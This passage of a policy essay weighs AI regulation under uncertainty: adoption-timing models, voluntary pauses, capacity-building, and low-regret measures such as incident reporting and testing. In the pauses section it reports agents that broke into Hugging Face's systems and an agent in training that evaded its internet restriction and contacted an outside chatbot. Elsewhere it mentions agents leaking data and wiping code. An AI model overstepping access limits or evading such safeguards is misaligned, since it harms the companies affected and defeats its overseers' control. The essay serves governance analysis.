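Here μ is the current probability that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly rate at which disaster strikes if it is, and η is the chance that the industry cannot switch back. The loss from getting stuck is the total over all future years. In this model, irreversibility is the only reason to delay. If every industry could switch back, η would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it became more productive.

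In the illustration, if a disaster is coming, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half of the industries that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage is between one and five times an industry's output. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 per cent.

Acemoglu and Lensman argue that a better technology should spread more slowly, because a more capable technology does more damage in a disaster and a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The size of the effect depends heavily on their discount rate of 4 per cent. At that rate, a permanent loss that grows by 3.8 per cent a year counts as 500 times its present yearly size, compared with 71 times for a loss that grows by 2.6 per cent. The result reverses in industries where the damage would be smaller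 than the value of what the technology produces, so faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner in those industries.

In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing early use, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen.

The economist Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, disputes the assumption that time alone reveals whether AI is harmful. In his model, harms come to light only when people use the technology, and wider use reveals them sooner. He calls this "learning by doing", as opposed to "lab learning", in which researchers discover harms without anyone adopting the technology.

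His model has two periods. Full use of AI brings a benefit b in each period, and a damage d that exceeds b if AI is harmful. The planner chooses how widely to adopt in the first period and can revise the choice in the second. If adoption is reversible, full adoption now has an expected value of

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b,

where μ is the probability that AI is harmful and δ is the weight on the second period. The last term is the reward for learning. If no harm appears, society carries on and enjoys the benefit again, and if harm appears, it stops.

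Some invented numbers show how much the assumptions matter. Let b be 1, d be 3 and δ be 0.9, and suppose that a laboratory would detect a real harm half the time. The table gives the share of the economy that should adopt AI in the first period. (The formula in Gans's 2024 manuscript for the fourth column contains an algebraic slip, so those shares come directly from the model's expected payoffs.)

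| Probability that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible | Learning by doing, irreversible | Lab learning, reversible | Lab learning, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100% | 100% | 59% | 100% | 0% |
| 35% | 0% | 100% | 46% | 0% | 0% |

An optimist who puts the probability of harm at 30 per cent would adopt AI fully if there were nothing to learn. If adoption is irreversible and laboratories can discover the harm, the same optimist should wait, as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend. A mild pessimist who puts the probability at 35 per cent would adopt nothing if there were nothing to learn, but should adopt AI on a limited scale, even irreversibly, if using it is the only way to discover the harm.

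The disagreement arises partly because the two models address different harms. Gans is mainly concerned with lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can notice and survive. He argues that laboratory tests may miss harms that depend on how people adapt, as when a new social media algorithm looks harmless at first and changes behaviour later. Learning by doing is useless for a catastrophe that gives no clear sign before it happens. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early use might speed up learning but might also increase the danger. Governments could follow both papers by letting AI spread quickly where its harms are visible and reversible, and slowly elsewhere.

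Gans also points out that waiting can close options unnoticed. By the time a harm appears, the industry may have committed itself to one type of AI, leaving no safer design to switch to. He cites nuclear power, where military needs shaped the early choice of reactor and the industry then stuck with it. Public funding for less popular designs would leave regulators with an alternative.

### What if every year of waiting costs lives?

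In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the only harm from delay is lost output, whereas Bostrom counts the deaths that occur in the meantime. Considering only the interests of people alive today, he compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

Suppose that people have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence went well, Bostrom supposes, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If it went badly, everyone would die at once. Launching now instead of never would increase life expectancy as long as the risk x satisfied

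(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any risk below 97 per cent. The size of the prize drives this result. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

Society can also wait while researchers make AI safer. Each year of waiting then reduces the risk of disaster by some proportion, but about 2.5 per cent of people die before seeing the benefits. In the simplest version, society should launch once the remaining risk has fallen to

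(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is today's yearly death rate, m₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which the risk declines. The table applies this formula to several cases.

| Initial risk of disaster | Wait if the risk falls 1% a year | Wait if it falls 10% a year | Wait if it falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none | 0.7 years |
| 20% | none | 0.7 years | 1.3 years |
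| 50% | none | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 1.9 years |
| *Risk at which waiting stops* | 69% | 19% | 1% |

In this model, long waits make sense only if the initial risk is high and safety research is neither very fast nor hopeless. The bottom row shows the risk that remains when it is best to stop waiting. If research reduces the risk by 10 per cent a year, there is still a 19 per cent chance at that point that everyone will die.

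Bostrom adds that valuing later years of life less, or being averse to risk, usually lengthens the wait, while expecting a better quality of life after success shortens it. The timing of the pause matters most. He expects safety research to go fastest just after the dangerous system exists, because researchers can then examine the system itself. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing for months or a few years, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If researchers can also test the system, society should base the launch date on the results instead of fixing it in advance.

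These conclusions depend on leaving out future generations. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that counting them could justify very long delays, if the delays reduced the risk of extinction. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he cautioned that finding the best timing overall would require considering other important factors. Critics doubt that this caution will have much effect. One commenter on the paper's LessWrong post expected people to quote it as a general case for acceleration. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads it as such a case and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

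What a developer would do also depends on whose interests count. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, a 2021 essay, finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that people who care mainly about their own survival should accept a higher one. A company's leaders might therefore launch earlier than the public would want, even if everyone agreed on the odds.

Bostrom lists ways a pause could backfire, though he does not claim that governments should prevent pauses or impose them. If a pause came too early and nothing happened, people might refuse a later one that they needed. An exemption for national security could push the work into military programmes. Computer chips could keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ended. A temporary pause could also become permanent, because each year's decision makers might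 prefer to leave the risk to the next.

He considers some of these dangers smaller when a leading developer voluntarily slows down and gives up part of its lead. Such a pause needs no new enforcement agency and tends to end once competitors catch up. A government moratorium could last longer but would be more likely to continue after it is no longer needed, and an international ban would be the hardest to reverse.

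### The pauses of August and September 2026

Developers recently tried voluntary pauses. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

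These pauses were easy to reverse. The companies kept their models, staff and computers, and restarted the work when they chose. The pauses also did little visible commercial damage. OpenAI began to release its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, according to AFP's *OpenAI Begins Rollout of New Powerful AI Model GPT-6 Astra*. Later that month, Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* that the company's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, based on unnamed sources. But revenue is a poor measure of the damage, because it comes from models that had already finished training.

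It is less clear that the August pause achieved its purpose. On 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run restarted, an agent in training evaded a restriction on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*). OpenAI stopped that run and announced a wider pause covering other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the decision to earlier incidents (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*). It also reported that OpenAI had set no fixed date for resuming and would do so when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

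The second pause may do more damage. On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its competitors kept going, with Anthropic launching Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September.

The two episodes support Bostrom's view that a leading developer can pause briefly without closing off future options. They are weak evidence about a pause that lasts for years, binds every company or requires governments to check compliance. They also show that the usefulness of a pause depends on the safety work done during it.

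### Build capacity now and restrict later?

In *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well if the need becomes clear. Bullock (2026) presents this as better than either leaving the industry to regulate itself or restricting new systems until developers prove them safe.

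Their argument has four assumptions:

- within ten years, AI could change society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did;
- nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, or how best to govern them;
- a technology with such important military uses will eventually need some government oversight;
- governments need years to build the capacity for that oversight.

The last assumption is the reason to start now. Recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and writing flexible laws all take a long time, so a government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late.

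The argument for leaving many of the problems superintelligence might bring until it can help solve them fails if people make lasting decisions before it exists, for example about who controls it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers this argument. According to this argument, only work on alignment is urgent, because preparations for the other problems will be useless if the system is badly misaligned, and the system can help solve them if it does what people want. Even if that is right, it is no reason to delay testing and incident reports, which help people find out whether a system is aligned.

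Winter and Bullock claim that their measures, which include reporting rules, testing and better hiring, would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies. Their best example is a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration, which they say would have required about five companies to each email the government every few months. They admit that protecting whistleblowers could lead to some frivolous lawsuits and that compulsory audits would be more demanding. Their claim is plausible for the lightest measures, but it depends on how officials write the rules, and they warn that reporting requirements could become onerous.

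Winter and Bullock make a bolder claim about public spending. They would set almost no limit on the money, work and political capital a government puts into keeping its options open. They say that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being wasted, a 5 per cent chance of some positive impact would justify its cost a thousand times over.

The arithmetic works only if "some positive impact" is very large. At Posner's $600 trillion valuation of extinction, a programme that costs $10 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of working breaks even if success reduces the chance of extinction by a thirtieth of a percentage point. To be worth a thousand times its cost, it would have to reduce that chance by 33 percentage points. The sceptic thinks the whole risk is far smaller than that, so on that view no programme could achieve it.

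The more modest claim that governments should spend much more is easier to defend. Suppose, for illustration, that one point in the worked example is worth 1 per cent of US GDP, or about $310 billion. The sceptic would then pay up to $240 billion to be fully prepared, and the concerned observer up to $3.9 trillion. A testing institute with a budget of $300 million would cost about a thousandth of a point. At these values, even the sceptic should not object to the public expense if the institute provides a small part of the preparation. The sceptic objects instead to the burden on companies and to what officials might do with their new powers. But the amount each observer would pay is still limited, and experts hired later will probably add less than those hired first.

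A strategy meant to keep options open can close them if it uses political capital without limit. A government that persuades reluctant legislators to pass a reporting law may have less influence left when it needs a stronger one. If it justifies the law by warning of an imminent disaster that does not come, people may ignore the next warning.

The first objection Winter and Bullock answer is that officials with new tools will look for reasons to use them. They reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that an unprepared government might panic and regulate badly. Preparing could thus make bad regulation more or less likely, and the worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that imposing licensing by mistake in the benign world loses 20 points, and that preparing makes this mistake more likely. For the sceptic, an increase of just over 4 percentage points in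 that chance would cancel the whole benefit of preparing, even if no points were deducted for preparing itself. For the concerned observer, preparing would still be worthwhile even if the mistake were certain in that world.

Another objection is that flexible rules weaken democracy, because agencies can change them without a vote or much public comment. Winter and Bullock acknowledge the trade-off but argue that failing to prepare could lead to something less democratic, such as a rushed and secretive government takeover of AI development. Others prefer private governance, in which independent bodies check the companies. Winter and Bullock reply that the main proposals for this still require a competent public office to license those bodies. A voluntary consortium also cannot force a company to comply.

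They limit their own proposal by not recommending a broad expansion of emergency powers, which a government could use to punish opponents or entrench itself. They cite the US Department of War's dispute with Anthropic, a domestic company, in which the government appeared to them to be misusing powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But in the severe world a government must be able to stop a dangerous system as well as detect it, and this restraint makes stopping it harder. They also favour laws that take effect only when a defined danger appears. Such laws could supply some of the needed power in advance, but legislators would have to agree on the trigger before anyone had seen the danger.

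## Which AI measures come out as low-regret?

A government can adopt some capacity measures and reject others. Incident reports, testing offices and standby laws have different downsides and help in different scenarios. "AI regulation" is an even broader category. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that US state legislators introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, on subjects from deepfakes to rogue systems. Four questions about each measure are more useful than the label. What are its downsides if AI proves benign? How much does it help if the risks are manageable or severe? Can a later government reverse it? Does it produce information that could change a decision?

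Most of the candidate measures can be combined, so the natural comparison is between adding a measure and leaving it out, with everything else unchanged. If a measure makes things worse in the benign world, where AI turns out to be harmless, and better in the other two, adding it brings regret only in the benign world, equal to the loss there. Such a measure is therefore low-regret if that loss is small.

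Whether a measure is worth adopting also depends on its gains and how likely they are. With the probabilities in the worked example, the sceptic should adopt a measure that helps only in the manageable world if its gain there is more than 19 times (0.95 / 0.049) its loss in the benign one. If the measure helps only in the severe world, the gain has to be more than 950 times the loss. For the concerned observer, the multiples are 1.7 and 2.5. So the sceptic has much more reason to adopt protection against ordinary, containable harms than protection against catastrophe alone, even if both lose the same amount in the benign world.

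### Three lists and how people made them

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a list in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They start from four approaches to governing a new technology: analysing risks in advance, precaution, legal liability, and resilience, which means the capacity of a system to deal with harm. They choose resilience because they doubt that anyone can identify AI's risks before people use it. Liability does better in their view, but it works badly when nobody can prove what caused a harm. They then sort other people's proposals for resilience into four groups:

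- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets;
- building the capacity for defence and policymaking, through research on risks, transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, technical staff in government and international cooperation;
- measures that help directly whatever happens to AI, including early-warning systems, defences against known dangers, incident reports, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers;
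- measures that spread AI and its oversight more widely, such as open releases, more competition and several regulators instead of one.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" and hope that people with very different beliefs about AI can agree on them. They recommend the fourth only cautiously, because it could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

Their label is a claim about benefits, while the strict no-regrets test also includes costs. Fair labour markets, for example, might require taxes or wage laws that economists would dispute even if AI did not exist.

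In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock start from the opposite premise, that AI may soon transform society. They looked for measures that would give governments more information or more ability to act while placing only negligible burdens on AI companies. They did not use cost to the taxpayer as a criterion. Their list contains transparency and reporting rules, whistleblower protection, information sharing between governments, flexible rules and definitions, testing, security for model weights, and better hiring. They also want Congress not to override state AI laws until it has a replacement. They concede that most of these policies would be redundant if AI progress levels off, which is hard to square with a strict no-regrets claim unless the measures bring other benefits.

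The third list comes from a Delphi study that Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) ran at RAND in January and February 2025 and describe in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*. In a Delphi study, experts rate the options separately, see how the group answered, and then rate them again. The 24 participants, all based in the United States, judged 11 categories of legal and policy measures over three rounds. The researchers wanted to know which ones would give developers an incentive to make a catastrophe less likely.

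The panel rated most categories as uncertain in both desirability and feasibility, and it became more sceptical about feasibility as the rounds went on. The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors were the least promising. Participants also thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest well-structured disclosure programmes and legal safe harbours, which protect researchers who look for flaws, as improvements that could come sooner.

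Other groups of experts have been more favourable to compulsory measures. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), 76 experts rated 27 measures, and the three they favoured most were outside audits before a model's release, incident reports and risk assessments. A Delphi study in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* concluded that voluntary action by developers needs to be backed by rules and enforcement. Part of the difference comes from the questions. Experts in the 2024 survey judged whether measures would work and were technically feasible, while RAND's panel also considered whether a law was desirable and could realistically come about. An expert could think that audits catch dangerous models and still rate a compulsory audit law poorly. All three studies rely on opinions, and a panel of 24 could easily have given different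 ratings with other members.

Narayanan and Kapoor's sceptical list and Winter and Bullock's risk-focused list both include transparency rules, incident reports, whistleblower protection, technical staff in government and cooperation between countries. RAND's panel supports the shared measures that give people reasons to disclose risks. Narayanan and Kapoor also agree with Winter and Bullock in opposing a general licensing system at present. The two lists differ on who should have access to powerful models: only Winter and Bullock include protecting model weights from theft, and only Narayanan and Kapoor include encouraging open releases.

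This agreement is weaker evidence than independent agreement would be, because each pair was deliberately looking for policies that the other side could accept. The overlap mainly shows that such policies exist, not that they work.

### Eight measures

Publishing safety policies costs large AI developers very little. California's transparency law, SB 53, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and adds further duties for those with yearly revenue above $500 million, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Many already disclose test results and safeguards when they release new models, and these disclosures count towards compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure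 Law* (2025). AEI's *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used chatbots to estimate that complying with New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year. At $100 an hour, the higher figure comes to $281,000, which is less than 0.06 per cent of $500 million.

But a rule that costs companies little because they already comply also adds little information. Its main effect is to stop them from quietly changing course. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish a required document or to follow its own framework, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. A company might respond by promising less in its framework. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting risk management can both raise safety and reduce developers' costs. Courts judge negligence by what is reasonable,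 not just by what is common, so even a voluntary standard can carry legal force. If documentation does save developers money, publication could pass the strict no-regrets test. However, this is a legal argument, not a measurement, and some lawyers give the opposite advice, telling companies to keep possible dangers out of writing. The policy is at least easy to revise. New York has already narrowed its definition of a large developer and reduced its penalties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

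Incident reporting has the strongest case of the eight measures, because most of its gains come in the manageable world. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects damaging AI accidents to become routine. He draws on Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, however good their safety devices. AI agents have already leaked sensitive information and wiped companies' code. Jackson also cites a Deloitte survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. If he is right, the sceptic's 4.9 per cent for the manageable world is too low, and a measure that helps firms learn from each other's accidents is worth more than the sceptic thinks.

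The value of incident reporting depends heavily on the details. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to the California Legislature. From 2028, New York's regulator will send the governor and legislative leaders a yearly report with anonymised incident data and suggested changes to the law, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2026) draws on nine cases from other safety-critical industries and considers whether to collect near misses, and whether the agency receiving reports should also be the regulator. A developer may be more candid with an agency that cannot punish it. Winter and Bullock would rather have sensitive reports go to the federal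 government because they doubt that states can handle them securely, but RAND's panel thought the federal route was the least likely to become available soon. Reporting also cannot help with a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller incidents.

Whistleblower protection can bring out information that a company has decided not to report. It requires almost nothing of companies that do not retaliate, though Winter and Bullock accept that very broad protection could help employees leave with trade secrets. A fiscal analysis for the California Legislature described the public cost of enforcing SB 53's protections as "unknown but potentially significant". SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address catastrophic risks, so an engineer who stumbles on a danger may not be covered.

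Winter and Bullock want a federal law that protects AI employees who report serious dangers, even when nobody has broken a rule. They give the example of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. They say that releasing such a model without warning would probably have been legal and might have done great harm. The argument is persuasive, but nobody knows how often an AI employee has stayed silent for lack of protection. A legislature can repeal the law later but cannot take back secrets already disclosed.

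Government testing and expert staff cost public money, and AI companies can offer salaries many times higher than a government's. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom a government could call on in an emergency without paying them all full-time. By the sceptic's multiple of 19, a testing institute that cost $300 million a year would be worth having if each year's work saved about $5.8 billion in the manageable world.

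Independent testers can also be useful when no catastrophe is expected. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a hospital tool, made by Epic, that seemed accurate at predicting sepsis in internal tests. In use, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which in practice meant that somebody had already spotted the infection. An office that tested only whether AI could help people make biological weapons would never have found this mistake. A broader remit therefore makes testing more attractive to sceptics, but it also spreads scarce experts more thinly and doesn't solve the problem of false alarms.

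Safety research funding restricts nobody, so Narayanan and Kapoor do not question its legitimacy and see it as a natural area for compromise. They suggest, for example, that researchers with opposing views work together. Research on reliability should also be useful in the benign world, because customers want reliable products. But as in Jones's model, the effect of the spending is unknown. A government can limit its losses by funding research in stages and stopping the programmes that produce nothing. It will find it harder to be sure that a grant pays for work that companies would not have done anyway.

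Security for model weights is easiest to justify when AI is most dangerous. A developer that detects a dangerous ability can delay a release, but the delay achieves little if a foreign intelligence service already has a copy of the model. Companies have their own reasons to protect valuable secrets, but they bear only part of the harm a thief could do, so they will probably spend too little. Winter and Bullock propose detailed voluntary standards, which the government could make a condition of federal grants and contracts. They also want intelligence agencies to share what they know about foreign plans. Winter and Bullock do not estimate what it would cost to keep out a determined state.

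If nearly all the benefit lies in the severe world, the sceptic's multiple is 950, and expensive protection will probably fail the test. Cheap standards might still pass, since stolen models could also be used for ordinary crime. Security is also worth less if an equally capable model is already available to download. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and warn against relying on any plan that fails if weights leak. They would put the effort into defences that still work after a leak.

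Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one such defence. Laboratories order custom DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Screening works the same way whether the buyer learned what to order from an AI system, a textbook or a colleague. It is the closest of the eight to a strict no-regrets measure because the threat it guards against does not depend on how AI turns out. Narayanan and Kapoor argue more generally that restricting access to dangerous materials and equipment protects against bioterrorism with or without AI, though they do not assess DNA screening itself.

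Whether screening is low-regret still depends on how many legitimate orders it delays and whether buyers can evade it by using a supplier that does not screen, splitting an order between several companies, or redesigning a sequence so that the software no longer recognises it. A careful scheme would track all of these. If the delays are short, even someone who thinks AI is harmless could support screening as ordinary protection against disease.

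Rules triggered by measured capabilities, which Winter and Bullock call if-then commitments, impose little burden until a model meets the trigger condition. For example, a government might require licences only once tests show that a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Such a trigger should go out of date more slowly than a threshold based on training cost, but it depends much more on the quality of the tests.

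In the worked example, suppose the government adopts licensing only after an alarm from the earlier test, which has an 80 per cent detection rate and a 10 per cent false-alarm rate. The sceptic then expects the rule to lose about 1.7 points compared with no new rules. The sceptic should accept it only if the false-alarm rate is below about 0.18 per cent, while the concerned observer should accept it at any false-alarm rate. The two could therefore argue about the trigger's standard of proof, which can be written into law, instead of the probability of catastrophe. Developers will benefit from a favourable result, so somebody else has to run or check the tests.

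### What if compliance costs more than expected?

A reporting rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 but never put into effect has a published cost estimate. The rule would have required developers of the most powerful models to report every quarter on their training plans, protection of model weights and safety test results (Federal Register, 2024). The tests included attempts to get a model to help with biological weapons, find and exploit software flaws, and copy itself. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. A company that no longer met the conditions for reporting would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new.

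*How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports that the department's own figure for this rule was 5,000 hours a year in total, for no more than 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 hours each for the five that Winter and Bullock expect, which is about half of one employee's working year. Winter and Bullock compare the burden to an occasional email, but even a short email can require someone to gather the information that goes into it.

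Trade associations said the estimate was much too low. Rinehart prompted three chatbots to estimate the first year's work in the role of a compliance officer, and got 280, 380 and 1,140 hours per company. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments firm suggested a yearly cost of $570,000 to $815,500 per company. None of these figures comes from a company that kept records of the work.

The last two columns of the table show how many AI accidents the rule must prevent in the manageable world, at each price, for each observer to favour it. The table assumes 15 companies and, for the first two rows, $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a Californian study that Rinehart cites. To keep the test hard, it counts only the manageable world and assumes that an accident there costs $1 billion. That figure is invented, though Jackson cites plausible scenarios that run from millions of dollars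 to billions.

| Estimate | Yearly cost, all companies | Sceptic | Concerned observer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, 333 hours each | $0.5 million | one in 97 years | one in 596 years |
| Highest chatbot, 1,140 hours each | $1.7 million | one in 28 years | one in 174 years |
| Executive's upper figure, $815,500 each | $12.2 million | one in 4 years | one in 25 years |

At the official cost, the sceptic can support the rule even with low expectations of it. The case is still good at three times that cost. At 24 times, it becomes doubtful, because quarterly reports would have to prevent a billion-dollar accident every four years, and the sceptic could reasonably say no. The concerned observer can support the rule at all three costs. Reporting is therefore still low-regret if the advocates' estimate is moderately wrong, but for the sceptic it is not low-regret under every error that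 critics have alleged.

Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. Rinehart reports that when the US Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. An agency could settle much of this argument by asking the first companies the rule covers to record their hours, then revising the rule after a year.

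The number of companies covered can matter more than the hours each one spends. A separate rule under California's privacy law requires businesses to assess the risks of how they handle personal data. The state's economists put the first-year cost at $6,768 per business, about a fifth of the federal rule's official cost per company. But if all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to comply, the total would be $354 million. By the same test, the sceptic would want the rule to prevent about seven accidents costing a billion dollars each in its first year. That standard would be unfair to a law that also protects privacy, but it shows why a reporting duty can be low-regret when it covers a dozen large developers and not when it covers a whole economy.

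Paperwork costs are also too small to explain the 2 points that capacity measures lose in the benign world of the worked example. If a point is worth $310 billion, as in the earlier illustration, even the executive's figure comes to about 0.00004 points a year. Anyone who thinks reporting would do serious damage must be worried about something else, such as delayed products, leaked secrets or the stricter rules that might follow. Those are real possibilities, but estimates of compliance hours do not measure them.

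### The measures against the methods

The next table compares adopting each measure on its own with adopting no new rules. "Yes" means that the method favours adopting the measure. Maximin considers only the severe world, where having no new rules has its worst result. Minimax regret favours a measure if its largest gain exceeds its largest loss. The robust decision making (RDM) column gives a condition under which the measure would fail. An asterisk marks a verdict that rests partly on published evidence. The other verdicts rest on reasoning about how the measure works.

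| Measure | Expected value: sceptic | Expected value: concerned | Maximin | Minimax regret | RDM: fails if | Value of information | Option value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety policies | Yes* | Yes* | Unclear | Yes* | Companies make vague promises | Low | Small |
| Incident reporting | Yes* | Yes* | Unclear | Yes* | Disaster comes without smaller incidents | High | Gives time to act |
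| Whistleblower protection | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | No competent office receives the warning | High | Gives time to act |
| Government testing and staff | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tests miss the danger | High if false alarms are rare* | High, because staff take years to recruit |
| Safety research funding | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Findings do not apply to newer systems | High | May create safer alternatives |
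| Security of model weights | Only if cheap | Yes | Yes | Yes | An equally capable model is freely available | None | High, because theft is permanent |
| DNA synthesis screening | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Buyers can use suppliers that do not screen | Low | Small |
| Capability-triggered rules | Only if false alarms are very rare | Yes | Yes | Yes | The trigger fires too late | None without tests | High if the law is ready in advance |

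The asterisks in the first two rows refer to evidence about costs, namely the estimates of compliance hours and the legal provisions that let companies reuse existing documents. The asterisk for testing refers to FRI's 2023 study, in which forecasters on both sides said that findings by outside evaluators would change their estimates. The size of the gain is a judgement for all eight measures. Surveys can show which measures experts expect to work, but nobody has compared similar developers with and without an incident-reporting law to see which had fewer accidents.

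The three columns from the concerned observer to minimax regret are almost uniform, so they do little to identify low-regret measures. When the only alternative is no new rules, licensing passes all three tests, and the pause passes maximin and minimax regret. The sceptic's column separates the measures better, because only the sceptic expects them to impose burdens without bringing benefits. Published policies and incident reports do best there. Weight security and capability triggers do worst, though their results depend on how much the security standards demand and how often the trigger would fire by mistake.

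Judging measures separately also hides how much they depend on each other. A capability trigger is useless if nobody runs the tests, and the tests are worth much less if no law lets officials act on the results. A whistleblower needs an office with staff who can understand the warning. If a government compared testing alone, and then a trigger alone, with having no new rules, it might reject both as a waste of money, even though the two together could be worth far more than they cost.

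## Where do low-regret measures fall short?

Incident reports, testing and DNA screening don't settle the most divisive questions about AI. Governments still have to decide whether to allow open-weight models, license developers, restrict exports or pause development. Each of these policies would protect or harm people depending on which dangers turn out to be real, so people who disagree about the dangers will disagree about the policies.

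### Measures with opposite effects

Publishing a model's weights lets anyone run, study and adapt it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that open release is protective if the main danger is people using AI against each other, because it keeps a few companies or governments from controlling the technology and gives defenders access to it. In a second essay for the institute, published in May 2026, they give the example of software that searches for security flaws automatically. Such tools have outperformed unaided humans for years and are free to download, yet they came to be used mainly for defense, partly because defenders have deeper access to the systems they test. But if a model is dangerous in itself, publishing its weights spreads the danger permanently. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, an essay on the US government's growing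 control over AI, adds that users can train the safeguards out of an open model.

Licensing limits advanced AI to a few companies, which a government can watch and, if necessary, stop. That helps if the technology could escape human control, but otherwise the concentration may do more harm than good. Licence holders face less competition, and when many products depend on one model, a single flaw exposes them all, much as flaws in Microsoft Windows let worms spread widely in the 2000s. Fewer researchers have the deep access required for safety work, and criminals can ignore the rules.

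Export controls on advanced chips slow rival developers, because training a leading model takes many thousands of chips. If AI turns out to be benign, the controls will have cost chip makers sales and delayed useful products abroad. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. They doubt that the controls keep dangerous abilities out of public reach, because they think freely available models trail the best ones by a few months at most.

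A pause gives researchers time to learn how to control AI, but it delays the benefits and may let a less careful rival take the lead. Enforcing a long pause also requires somebody with the power to monitor and stop AI work everywhere. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an international halt but still rate the risk of "bad lock-in" under their plan as medium. Bad lock-in means that harmful conditions become permanent, for example under a stable global dictatorship.

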